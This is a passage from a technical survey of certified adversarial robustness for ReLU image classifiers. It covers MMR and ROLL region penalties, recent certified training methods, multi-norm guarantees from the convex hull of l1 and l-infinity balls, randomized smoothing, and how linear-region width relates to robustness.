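| | MMR | 14.52 | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| | MMR + adversarial | 14.50 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
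| Traffic signs, 4/255 | Adversarial | 6.84 | 29.5 | 81.0 |
| | Wong–Kolter | 15.56 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| | MMR | 13.31 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| | MMR + adversarial | 14.88 | 38.3 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 27.04 | 52.5 | 88.5 |
| | Wong–Kolter | 38.91 | 46.6 | 48.0 |
| | MMR | 34.61 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| | MMR + adversarial | 35.38 | 47.9 | 54.2 |

On MNIST, attacks succeed on 3.0% of the images for the adversarially trained network, but the verifiers cannot certify any image. Adding MMR to adversarial training gives a robust error of exactly 3.6%. Wong–Kolter training gives 4.4%, or eight more images out of 1,000. The RS loss of Xiao and colleagues, which directly penalizes unstable units, gives between 4.9% and 5.7% with the same architecture.

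The clearest gain is on Fashion-MNIST, where MMR with adversarial training has a lower upper bound than Wong–Kolter training and a test error seven points lower. On CIFAR-10, its test error is 3.5 points lower, but its upper bound is 6.2 points higher. A better verifier could bring that bound at most 0.1 points below the Wong–Kolter network's 48.0%, because attacks already succeed on 47.9% of the images.

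Training with MMR alone gives narrow gaps between the bounds, but the resulting networks are less robust under attack than networks trained with both MMR and adversarial training. On traffic signs, attacks raise the error to 49.5% with MMR alone and to 29.5% with adversarial training alone. So most of the robustness seems to come from training on attacked images, while the wide regions make it provable.

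In $l_2$, Wong–Kolter training has the lower upper bound on three of the four data sets with convolutional networks. On the fourth, traffic signs, its bound is 34.7%, against 33.2% for MMR with adversarial training. The mixed integer program ran out of time on almost every image in $l_2$, so the upper bounds come from the Wong–Kolter bound alone. This favours Wong–Kolter training, which optimizes that bound.

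Croce and colleagues also evaluated a network that Hein and Andriushchenko had trained with a penalty on differences between the score gradients. On MNIST with one hidden layer, at an $l_2$ radius of 0.3, its upper bound was 7.2%, close to the 6.4% of MMR with adversarial training and the 5.2% of Wong–Kolter training, and far below the 16.9% of adversarial training alone. Limiting gradients can therefore make a network easier to certify even when the penalty doesn't explicitly involve regions.

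### What the region term contributes

A penalty on the decision distance alone would resemble the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues. To test whether the region term is needed, Croce and colleagues trained fully connected networks with only the second term of MMR, the decision-distance penalty, and compared them with networks trained with full MMR that had similar test errors. The table gives average $l_2$ bounds on the robustness radius. The lower bounds come from the Wong–Kolter method, which is not built to favour wide regions, and the upper bounds come from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

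| Data set, hidden layers | Lower, full | Lower, decision term only | Upper, full | Upper, decision term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

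The region term raises the lower bound every time. For the traffic sign network with ten hidden layers, removing the term reduces the lower bound from 0.64 to 0.12. Part of this drop is a real loss of robustness, since the attack on the network trained without the term finds adversarial images at an average distance of 0.48, less than the 0.64 proven for full MMR.

On Fashion-MNIST with ten layers, the upper bounds are almost equal with and without the region term, so the term may have mainly made existing robustness provable. With one layer, the network trained without the term may even be more robust, because the attack has to move the input by 1.30 instead of 0.85, but that network's proven radius is only 0.31.

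### How often the exact radius is available

MMR makes the exact $l_2$ radius available for up to 99.97% of test images in fully connected networks, but for at most 0.09% in convolutional ones. Network size probably explains part of the difference. The convolutional network for MNIST has 4,804 hidden units, compared with 1,024 in each fully connected network. More units produce more hyperplanes, and one nearby hyperplane is enough to make $d_B$ smaller than $d_D$. The units of a convolutional layer also share their weights, so training cannot move their hyperplanes independently.

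Where exact radii are available, they show how loose other bounds are. They exceed the Wong–Kolter lower bounds by about 7% on Fashion-MNIST and by less than 1% on traffic signs. The figure for MNIST with one hidden layer is 14%, but it is based on only 0.20% of the test images.

The Carlini–Wagner attack's distance was at least 20% too large for 1,145 of the traffic sign images, or about 9%. All of these results come from one network with unusually wide regions, so the share may differ for other networks.

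MMR also affects convolutional weights. On MNIST, the MMR networks have sparse filters in both convolutional layers, while the other networks' second-layer filters are less sparse. Croce and colleagues suggest that this sparsity helps both the Wong–Kolter bound and the mixed integer solver, in line with the speedups Xiao and colleagues got from sparse weights.

### Training for stable gradients

Lee and colleagues widen linear regions to stabilize the network's gradients, not its predictions. Their penalty therefore doesn't use labels or the distance to the decision boundary, and an input with a stable gradient satisfies it equally well whether or not the network classifies that input correctly.

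The direct approach would be to subtract $\lambda\, d_B(x)$ from the training loss. Lee and colleagues consider this too rigid, because the distance depends only on the nearest hyperplane and may grow without limit, since it has a gradient norm in its denominator. They relax the problem in three steps.

The first constraint is $|f^{(l)}_j(x)|\ge1$ for every hidden unit at every training point. This restricts the network very little, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes neither the network's function nor any distance. Any network can therefore meet the constraint unless a training point lies exactly on a region edge.

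Under this requirement, the distance to a unit's hyperplane is at least $1/\|\nabla f^{(l)}_j(x)\|_2$. The second step maximizes this lower bound instead of the distance, which amounts to making the gradients small. The third step replaces the hard requirement by a hinge, so that each unit contributes

$$\|\nabla f^{(l)}_j(x)\|_2^2+C\max\big(0,\,1-|f^{(l)}_j(x)|\big).$$

This is close to the objective of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps its weights small while requiring a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here, each hidden unit takes the place of the classifier, and a data point may lie on either side of the unit's boundary.

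At B with $C=1$, the unit for $x_1$ contributes $1+0.5=1.5$ and the unit for $x_2$ contributes $1+0.8=1.8$. Unlike $d_B$, these values change if the units are rescaled, but minimizing them still favors distant hyperplanes. A unit with gradient norm $s$ whose hyperplane is at distance $d$ contributes $s^2+C\max(0,1-sd)$. For the $s$ that minimizes it, this contribution equals $C-C^2d^2/4$ if $d^2\le 2/C$, and $1/d^2$ otherwise. Both expressions decrease as $d$ grows.

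The final loss, ROLL ("robust local linearity"), averages these contributions over the $\gamma$ percent of units with the largest values. The tuned MNIST networks use all units ($\gamma=100$), which removes the sorting step and makes training less sensitive to the other settings.

The loss depends on the gradient of every hidden unit. On MNIST, computing these gradients with parallel forward passes instead of backpropagation cut the time for a training step from 0.31 to 0.027 seconds, but an ordinary step takes only 0.0013 seconds.

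Sampling removes most of the remaining cost. The sum of the squared gradient norms can be split by input coordinate:

$$\sum_{l,j}\|\nabla f^{(l)}_j(x)\|_2^2=\sum_{k=1}^{D}\ \sum_{l,j}\Big(\frac{\partial f^{(l)}_j(x)}{\partial x_k}\Big)^2.$$

One can therefore draw a few coordinates $k$ at random, compute only their derivatives, and scale the result up. The estimate is correct on average. With 3 of the 784 pixels, a step took 0.0030 seconds, and accuracy and region distances were comparable to those with the full loss.

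The next table gives the $l_2$ region distances on the MNIST test set for a four-layer fully connected network. The last column is the number of different regions of constant gradient that contain the 10,000 test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Median $d_B$ | Largest $d_B$ | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, $C=0.25$ | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
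| ROLL, $C=1$ | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median grows about fifteenfold at the same accuracy, and about fiftyfold when accuracy drops by one percentage point. In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions contain similar-looking digits from different classes, such as 1 and 7.

These regions are still small for certifying labels. The fully connected MMR networks certify an average $l_2$ radius of 0.22 to 0.31 on MNIST from a single region, roughly ten times the largest median here. Only the order of magnitude is comparable, because the architectures differ and the MMR figures are averages rather than medians.

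The method also works on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. On recordings of Japanese vowels, where the task is to identify which of nine speakers is talking, the median region distance rose by a factor of 3.4 at the same accuracy and by a factor of 20 with a one percentage point loss in accuracy. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on the test set, so these figures are probably too high.

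For the Caltech-256 photographs, the researchers trained an 18-layer residual network, sampling 360 of the roughly 270,000 input values at each step. The median of the worst gradient distortions they found fell 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, while accuracy stayed at about 81%. The effect is much smaller than on MNIST, and the search does not prove that the worst possible distortions fell.

ROLL made almost no difference to the labels. Of the 1,024 distorted images, 40 changed their predicted class, two fewer than with ordinary training.

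### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) groups MMR with the RS loss and the polyhedral envelope penalty as earlier methods that add a geometric penalty to adversarial training. The leading methods for ReLU networks in $l_\infty$ now combine two estimates of the worst loss in the ball around a training image.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss. Interval arithmetic, here called interval bound propagation or IBP, gives an upper bound. A method called MTL-IBP simply mixes the two:

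$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}(x),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the mixture may be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove robustness, and a complete verifier has to compute the certificates after training. Other methods combine attacks and intervals differently. SABR, for instance, computes the intervals over a small box around the attacked image instead of over the whole ball.

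Training with intervals consistently gives better networks than training with tighter bounds, even though linear relaxations are much tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimize. MMR may have a similar weakness. When an update moves a region edge across a training point, the gradient at that point jumps, and $\bar d_D$ jumps with it.

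The newest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certified network, the student, to imitate the values the teacher computes just before its last layer. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT replaces the attack term with the divergence between the teacher's output probabilities on the clean image and the student's on the attacked one. This gives the student a finite target for its output margins, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards larger ones.

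Melis and colleagues compare these methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
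| SortNet (no ReLUs) | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

In 2019, MMR with adversarial training reached a certified accuracy of 45.8% at radius 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 64.6%. This result is not directly comparable with the newer ones, because the newer networks have seven layers and the verifier is much stronger. The table also does not show the highest accuracy achieved at this radius, since a network in the 2026 verification competition reached 66.04%.

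At 8/255, the ReLU methods perform almost equally well. De Palma repeated CC-Dist six times and got a mean of 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way, which is as wide as most of the gaps in that column. SortNet, a network with an $l_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of 1, is more than four points ahead. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

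At 8/255, a strong set of attacks reduces AD-CERT's accuracy to 36.69%, which is less than one percentage point above its certified accuracy, so a better verifier would not help much.

Verifiers still fail on networks trained with plain adversarial training. De Palma tested two CIFAR-10 teachers on 500 images each and certified 1.2% of the images at 2/255 and none at 8/255, although the teachers kept 73% and 42% accuracy under attack. The certified students' guarantees come with lower clean accuracy. AD-CERT's student is 9.5 points below its teacher at 2/255 and almost 20 points below at 8/255.

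None of the losses in the table includes a region distance, but CC-Dist and AD-CERT penalize the $l_1$ norm of the weights. This penalty cut the number of unstable units by two thirds in experiments by Xiao and colleagues, so networks trained with CC-Dist or AD-CERT may have wide regions as a side effect.

The closest relative of MMR among recent losses is IBP-R. It adds a penalty proportional to

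$$\sum_{l,j}\max\big(0,\,u^{(l)}_j\big)\,\max\big(0,\,-\ell^{(l)}_j\big)$$

to adversarial training, where $\ell$ and $u$ are the interval bounds of each hidden unit over the ball. Each term is twice the area of the triangle that relaxes an unstable ReLU. The sum is zero only if the intervals prove every unit stable, which implies $d_B\ge\epsilon$. In De Palma's tests, IBP-R certified 60.84% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 61.74% with a teacher, compared with 64.43% for CC-Dist. He left it out of the distillation experiments at 8/255 because it performs much worse there.

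## Guarantees for every l_p norm from two distances

MMR and Wong–Kolter training both require choosing a norm in advance, but an attacker can use a different one. Croce and Hein show that, inside a linear region, guarantees in $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ together imply a useful guarantee in every $l_p$ norm between them.

### Why one norm does not cover another

On MNIST, a network trained with the Wong–Kolter method for $l_\infty$ robustness has a proven robust error of 4.4% at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1. At an $l_1$ radius of 1 or an $l_2$ radius of 0.3, the Wong–Kolter bound certifies none of the test images for this network. Attacks at those radii succeed on less than 4% of the images, so the network may well be robust there too.

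The network trained for $l_\infty$ robustness on traffic signs is itself vulnerable to $l_1$ attacks. Its proven robust error is 36.6% at an $l_\infty$ radius of 4/255, but attacks with an $l_1$ radius of 3 raise its error to 87.8%.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) constructs a task in which this conflict is unavoidable. The label is 1 or $-1$. One feature equals the label most of the time, and $d$ noisy features have a mean of $\eta$ times the label, with $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. A classifier that uses only the first feature resists every $l_\infty$ change smaller than 1, but an $l_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse that feature. A classifier that adds up the noisy features resists the $l_1$ attacker, but an $l_\infty$ attacker can shift each of them by $2\eta$ and reverse all their means. At these two budgets,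 every classifier has an error of at least 50%, averaged over the two attacks. The conflict may be less severe on real data sets.

### What the two balls imply without linearity

Suppose that the class is constant on the $l_1$ ball of radius $\epsilon_1$ and on the $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon_\infty$ around $x$. If $\epsilon_\infty<\epsilon_1<d\,\epsilon_\infty$, neither ball contains the other. A perturbation $\delta$ that changes the class must leave both. The standard norm inequalities $\|\delta\|_p\ge\|\delta\|_\infty$ and $\|\delta\|_p\ge\|\delta\|_1/d^{1/q}$ then give the radius

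$$\max\big(\epsilon_\infty,\ \epsilon_1/d^{1/q}\big).$$

For an MNIST image, with $d=784$, $\epsilon_1=1$ and $\epsilon_\infty=0.1$, the $l_2$ radius is the larger of 0.1 and $1/28\approx0.036$. The $l_1$ guarantee adds nothing.

These inequalities treat the two conditions separately, although $\delta$ must satisfy both. At least one coordinate must change by $\epsilon_\infty$, and the changes must add up to at least $\epsilon_1$. The smallest such $\delta$ in $l_p$ changes one coordinate by $\epsilon_\infty$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other $d-1$. The largest $l_p$ ball inside the union of the two balls therefore has radius

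$$\Big(\epsilon_\infty^p+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

In the example this is 0.105, hardly an improvement. The smallest perturbation changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.00115.

### The convex hull

That perturbation does not change an affine classifier's prediction. It is a weighted average of two others, with weights of about 0.1 and 0.9. One changes a single pixel by 1, which uses the whole $l_1$ budget, and the other shifts every pixel by 0.0013, far below the $l_\infty$ limit. The lead over a rival class is an affine function, so its value at a weighted average of two points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, which is positive if both values are.

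The same reasoning covers every weighted average of points from the two balls. These averages form the convex hull of the union.

The distance formula for hyperplanes gives the largest $l_p$ ball in the hull. If a hyperplane enters the interior of neither ball, we can scale its affine function to equal 1 at $x$ and call the resulting gradient $w$. The hyperplane's $l_1$ distance from $x$ is $1/\|w\|_\infty$, so each weight has absolute value at most $1/\epsilon_1$. Its $l_\infty$ distance is $1/\|w\|_1$, so the absolute values of the weights sum to at most $1/\epsilon_\infty$.

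The $l_p$ distance is $1/\|w\|_q$, and the closest hyperplane is the one with the largest $\|w\|_q$. To maximize this norm, set as many weights as possible to $1/\epsilon_1$ and put the remainder into one more. With $k=\lfloor\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty\rfloor$ and $\alpha=\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-k$, there are $k$ weights of $1/\epsilon_1$ and one of $\alpha/\epsilon_1$, so the radius is

$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{(k+\alpha^q)^{1/q}}.$$

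Croce and Hein derive the same formula from the faces of the hull. If $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is a whole number, the $l_2$ radius is $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. In the example it is $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.316$, about three times the radius from the union. The closest possible hyperplane has ten equal weights, and the shortest way to reach it shifts ten pixels by 0.1 each.

The hull formula does not include the dimension, so for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and the same two radii, the hull still gives 0.316, while the union gives only 0.101. The hull's advantage is greatest when $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty=\sqrt d$, where its $l_2$ radius is about 3.8 times the union's for $d=784$ and 5.3 times for $d=3{,}072$.

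### Why the argument needs a linear region

The hull formula can fail when the classifier is not affine. In the small network with score $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$, the point $C=(0.2,-0.1)$ has a true $l_1$ radius of 0.7 and a true $l_\infty$ radius of 0.6. The hull formula would give an $l_2$ radius of 0.690, but the true one is 0.632. The inputs just above the decision boundary's bend at $(0,\frac12)$ are adversarial, and they lie outside both balls but inside the hull. The union formula, which holds for every classifier, gives a valid radius of 0.608.

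Croce and Hein therefore apply the hull formula to the hyperplanes of one linear region. Write $d_{B,p}$ and $d_{D,p}$ for the region distance and the local decision distance in $l_p$, and let

$$\rho_1=\min(d_{B,1},\,d_{D,1}),\qquad \rho_\infty=\min(d_{B,\infty},\,d_{D,\infty}).$$

At a correctly classified input, the theorem states that for every $p$ between 1 and $\infty$

$$r_p(x)\ \ge\ \frac{\rho_1}{(k+\alpha^q)^{1/q}},\qquad k=\Big\lfloor\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_\infty}\Big\rfloor,\quad \alpha=\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_\infty}-k.$$

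The proof relies on the fact that no region edge or decision hyperplane enters the interior of the $l_1$ ball of radius $\rho_1$ or the $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\rho_\infty$. Both balls contain $x$, so they lie on the same side of each hyperplane, and so does their convex hull. The $l_p$ distance from $x$ to every hyperplane is therefore at least the value given by the hull formula, so the formula is a lower bound on the single-region certificate, $\min(d_{B,p},d_{D,p})$.

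At $A=(3,1)$, the nearest region edge is at distance 1 in every norm. The decision hyperplane is at $l_1$ distance 1 and $l_\infty$ distance $\frac23$. So $\rho_1=1$, $\rho_\infty=\frac23$, $k=1$ and $\alpha=\frac12$. The theorem then certifies an $l_2$ radius of $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.894$, which is the exact $l_2$ distance to the decision hyperplane. The norm inequalities would give 0.707 and the union 0.745.

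Computing $d_{B,p}$ and $d_{D,p}$ directly is better for certifying a network in one given norm, since their minimum is at least as large as the theorem's bound. The theorem is more useful for training, because it shows that increasing the distances in two norms is enough to guarantee a radius in all the others.

Tramèr and Boneh had already used the averaging argument for an attacker who combines, for example, 30% of an $l_1$ budget with 70% of an $l_\infty$ budget. Mixing gives the attacker no advantage against a classifier that is linear within both balls. They also describe a task where a nonlinear classifier can resist each attack separately but no classifier can resist the mixtures. Their CIFAR-10 networks were about as robust to mixtures as to the separate attacks, as one would expect of locally linear models.

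### Training in two norms at once

MMR-Universal applies the MMR penalty in $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ together:

$$\sum_{p\in\{1,\infty\}}\lambda_p\Big[\frac1{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d^i_{B,p}(x)}{\gamma_p}\Big)+\frac1{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\bar d^i_{D,p}(x)}{\gamma_p}\Big)\Big].$$

The distances are the same as in the single-norm penalty, but measured in each norm, and $K$ is the number of classes. The order of the hyperplanes can differ between norms. Each norm has its own weight $\lambda_p$ and target $\gamma_p$. The $l_\infty$ terms needed 4 to 13 times the weight of the $l_1$ terms, and the best targets were usually one to two times the radius used in testing. During training, $k_B$ falls from 20% to 5% of the hidden units.

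Croce and Hein took the $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ radii for testing largely from earlier papers. They chose the $l_1$ radius so that the hull formula gives slightly more than the intended $l_2$ radius, for example 0.316 instead of 0.3 on MNIST.

The table shows errors in percent for small convolutional networks. The $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ columns give proven upper bounds on the robust error. In the union columns, the attacker may use any of the three balls, so an image counts as provably robust only if robustness is proven for all three.

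| Data set ($l_1$, $l_2$, $l_\infty$ radii) | Training | Test error | $l_1$ | $l_2$ | $l_\infty$ | Union, attack | Union, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1, 0.3, 0.1) | Wong–Kolter $l_\infty$ | 1.21 | 100 | 100 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 100 |
| | Wong–Kolter $l_2$ | 1.11 | 100 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 100 |
| | MMR $l_2$ | 2.57 | 62.3 | 14.3 | 99.9 | 78.6 | 99.9 |
| | MMR-Universal | 3.04 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
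| Fashion-MNIST (1, 0.3, 0.1) | Wong–Kolter $l_\infty$ | 21.73 | 100 | 99.2 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 100 |
| | Wong–Kolter $l_2$ | 13.08 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 86.8 | 66.7 | 86.8 |
| | MMR $l_2$ | 12.85 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 100 | 95.8 | 100 |
| | MMR-Universal | 18.57 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 44.3 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| Traffic signs (3, 0.2, 4/255) | Wong–Kolter $l_\infty$ | 15.57 | 100 | 77.7 | 36.6 | 87.8 | 100 |
| | Wong–Kolter $l_2$ | 14.35 | 100 | 35.3 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 100 |
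| | MMR $l_2$ | 14.21 | 80.4 | 36.6 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 80.9 |
| | MMR-Universal | 15.98 | 51.5 | 34.6 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (2, 0.1, 2/255) | Wong–Kolter $l_\infty$ | 38.91 | 100 | 66.1 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 100 |
| | Wong–Kolter $l_2$ | 40.24 | 100 | 49.3 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 100 |
| | MMR $l_2$ | 40.93 | 98.0 | 56.3 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 98.0 |
| | MMR-Universal | 46.96 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

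Only MMR-Universal has a useful union guarantee on all four data sets. On traffic signs, its proven error is 52.4%. Attacks alone cause a higher error on every other network tested except one, which was adversarially trained in all three norms. Attacks cause an error of 45.2% on that network, but the verifiers certify no image for the union.

Training with MMR-Universal to obtain these proofs lowers accuracy, most visibly on CIFAR-10. It may also reduce actual robustness. On MNIST, its error under attack is 12.4%, compared with 4.8% for the network trained only in $l_\infty$.

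The proven errors in the table come from the Wong–Kolter bound in each norm and, for $l_\infty$ only, a mixed integer program. The hull theorem motivates the training but is not used in the evaluation. The $l_1$ bounds are looser because they lack the mixed integer program. On MNIST, $l_1$ attacks on the MMR-Universal network reach 6.4% error, far below the proven bound of 20.8%.

Using MMR in one norm and adversarial training in the other was not enough. On MNIST, MMR in $l_1$ with $l_\infty$ attacks gave proven errors of 15.7% in $l_1$ and 25.4% in $l_2$ but 100% in $l_\infty$. The reverse combination gave 30.2% in $l_\infty$ and 100% in the other two. (These $l_\infty$ figures use only the Wong–Kolter bound.)

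### Later work on several norms

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) say that MMR-Universal works only for small networks and relatively small radii. They apply the same geometry to adversarial training, using only $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ attacks and proving no guarantees. For CIFAR-10 radii of 12 in $l_1$ and 8/255 in $l_\infty$, the convex hull of the two balls contains an $l_2$ ball of radius 0.61, which covers the usual test radius of 0.5. Their union contains an $l_2$ ball of radius only 0.22. Three epochs of fine-tuning raised an $l_\infty$-trained network's accuracy under attacks from all three balls from 7.7% to 42.2%. Its accuracy under $l_2$ attacks was 68.1%, as good as that of methods that also train on $l_2$ attacks. These results fit Croce and Hein's conjecture that the hull result holds approximately for neural networks,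 but they don't certify robustness.

Attack-based results in 2026 still vary by norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks 30 defences and finds that a high rank in one norm does not imply a high rank in the others. One network trained for all three norms ranked near the top in $l_1$ but only 15th in $l_\infty$. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), again without proofs, reports 39.65% accuracy under attacks in all three norms on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

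Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and predicts the most frequent class, so its guarantees apply to this averaged classifier and hold only with high probability. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) combines certificates from different noise distributions and improves the average certified radius in both $l_1$ and $l_2$. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) varies the noise across input dimensions and improves certificates in several norms, with Laplace noise best for $l_1$ and Gaussian noise best for $l_\infty$. Because different noise produces a different averaged classifier, separate certificates of this kind do not together guarantee robustness over the union of the perturbation sets.

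Smoothing is weakest in $l_\infty$. Yang and Duan (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove that methods based only on how often each label occurs cannot give useful certificates at $l_p$ radii of order $\min(1,d^{1/p-1/2})$ when $d$ is large. For $l_\infty$ this limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also finds weak certificates for large $p$. Converting an $l_2$ certificate to $l_\infty$ likewise divides the radius by $\sqrt d$. For example, allowing a change of 0.05 in each of $n$ features requires an $l_2$ radius of $0.05\sqrt n$, which the method in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies for only some of the inputs.

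*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, a training method that is the main advance for certificates that hold with certainty. CURE computes SABR's loss, which uses a small box around an attacked image, for both $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ and trains on the larger one. It also adds a penalty that brings the output bounds for the two norms closer together, and each update keeps the part of ordinary training that points in the same direction as certified training. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii below, the penalty raised certified accuracy for the union from 16.8% to 23.6%, and the change to the updates raised it to 26.3%.

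The table gives the certified accuracy (in percent) for the union, computed by the complete verifier α,β-CROWN. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set | $l_1$, $l_2$, $l_\infty$ radii | $l_\infty$ training | $l_2$ training | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 94.9 | 2.6 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | 2, 1, 0.3 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 60.3 | 5.8 | 61.2 |
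| CIFAR-10 | 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 72/255, 36/255, 1/255 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 22.4 |

(The abstract's figures of 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6% are gains in percentage points over $l_\infty$ training, not accuracies. The TinyImageNet row covers only 170 images.)

MMR-Universal is older than CURE, which Jiang and colleagues call the first deterministic framework for certified robustness to several norms. The first MNIST row has the same $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ radii as the test of MMR-Universal and a larger $l_2$ radius, so the results can be compared directly. CURE certifies 97.5% of the images, compared with 79.2% for MMR-Universal. Even the network trained only in $l_\infty$ reaches 94.9%, whereas its counterparts in the earlier test certified nothing for the union. Much of the earlier failure at these radii therefore probably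 came from the networks and verifiers of the time, although training in one norm still falls far short at larger radii.

In every row, CURE's $l_2$ radius is larger than the hull formula would give. For an $l_1$ radius of 1 and an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255, for example, the formula gives 0.177, while CURE uses 0.5. The verifier therefore has to check each norm separately instead of relying on the hull. CURE's training leaves out $l_1$ because $l_1$ certification has looser bounds, takes more computation and has less mature tools. The $l_2$ part of training is approximate, since it propagates a box instead of an $l_2$ ball.

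## What region size and density do and do not say about robustness

MMR and related penalties widen linear regions to make robustness easier to prove. Wide regions and robustness often appear together in trained networks, but a network can have wide regions without being robust, or narrow regions without being fragile.

### Wide regions and robustness can come apart

Croce and colleagues proved that $r(x)\ge\min(d_B,d_D)$, so an input is robust if it is far from both the boundary of its region ($d_B$) and the decision hyperplane ($d_D$). A large $d_B$ does not guarantee robustness if $d_D$ is small.

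A linear classifier can be accurate but not robust, even though its $d_B$ is infinite because it is affine everywhere. Suppose there are two classes of 784-pixel images. Every pixel has a mean of 0.51 in one class and 0.49 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05. The classifier uses the sign of $\sum_i(x_i-0.5)$. This score averages 7.84 in the brighter class with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the classifier gets about one image in 100 million wrong. But darkening every pixel by 0.01, less than three steps on the 0–255 scale, brings an average bright image to the decision boundary.

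The converse, that a robust network must have wide regions, is also false. Two hidden units that cancel, as in the score $0.4-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, add a region edge anywhere without changing the function. One might object that such an edge is only an artefact of how the weights represent the function, but genuine kinks can be just as harmless. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a construction by Telgarsky that produces a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth from only $3n+4$ neurons. A similar sawtooth comes from the tent function

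$$T(t)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-\tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on $[0,1]$. Applying it ten times in a row gives a function $T^{10}$ with 512 teeth. Now let the score be

$$F(x)=1+2^{-10}\,T^{10}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Between 0 and 1, the score changes slope every 0.001 but stays between 1 and 1.001. It reaches zero only at $x=1.25$. The input $x=0.3$ therefore has a robustness radius of 0.95 but a region distance of 0.0002, almost 5,000 times smaller. The steepest slope is 4, so a Lipschitz certificate guarantees a radius of 0.25, which is much larger than the region distance.

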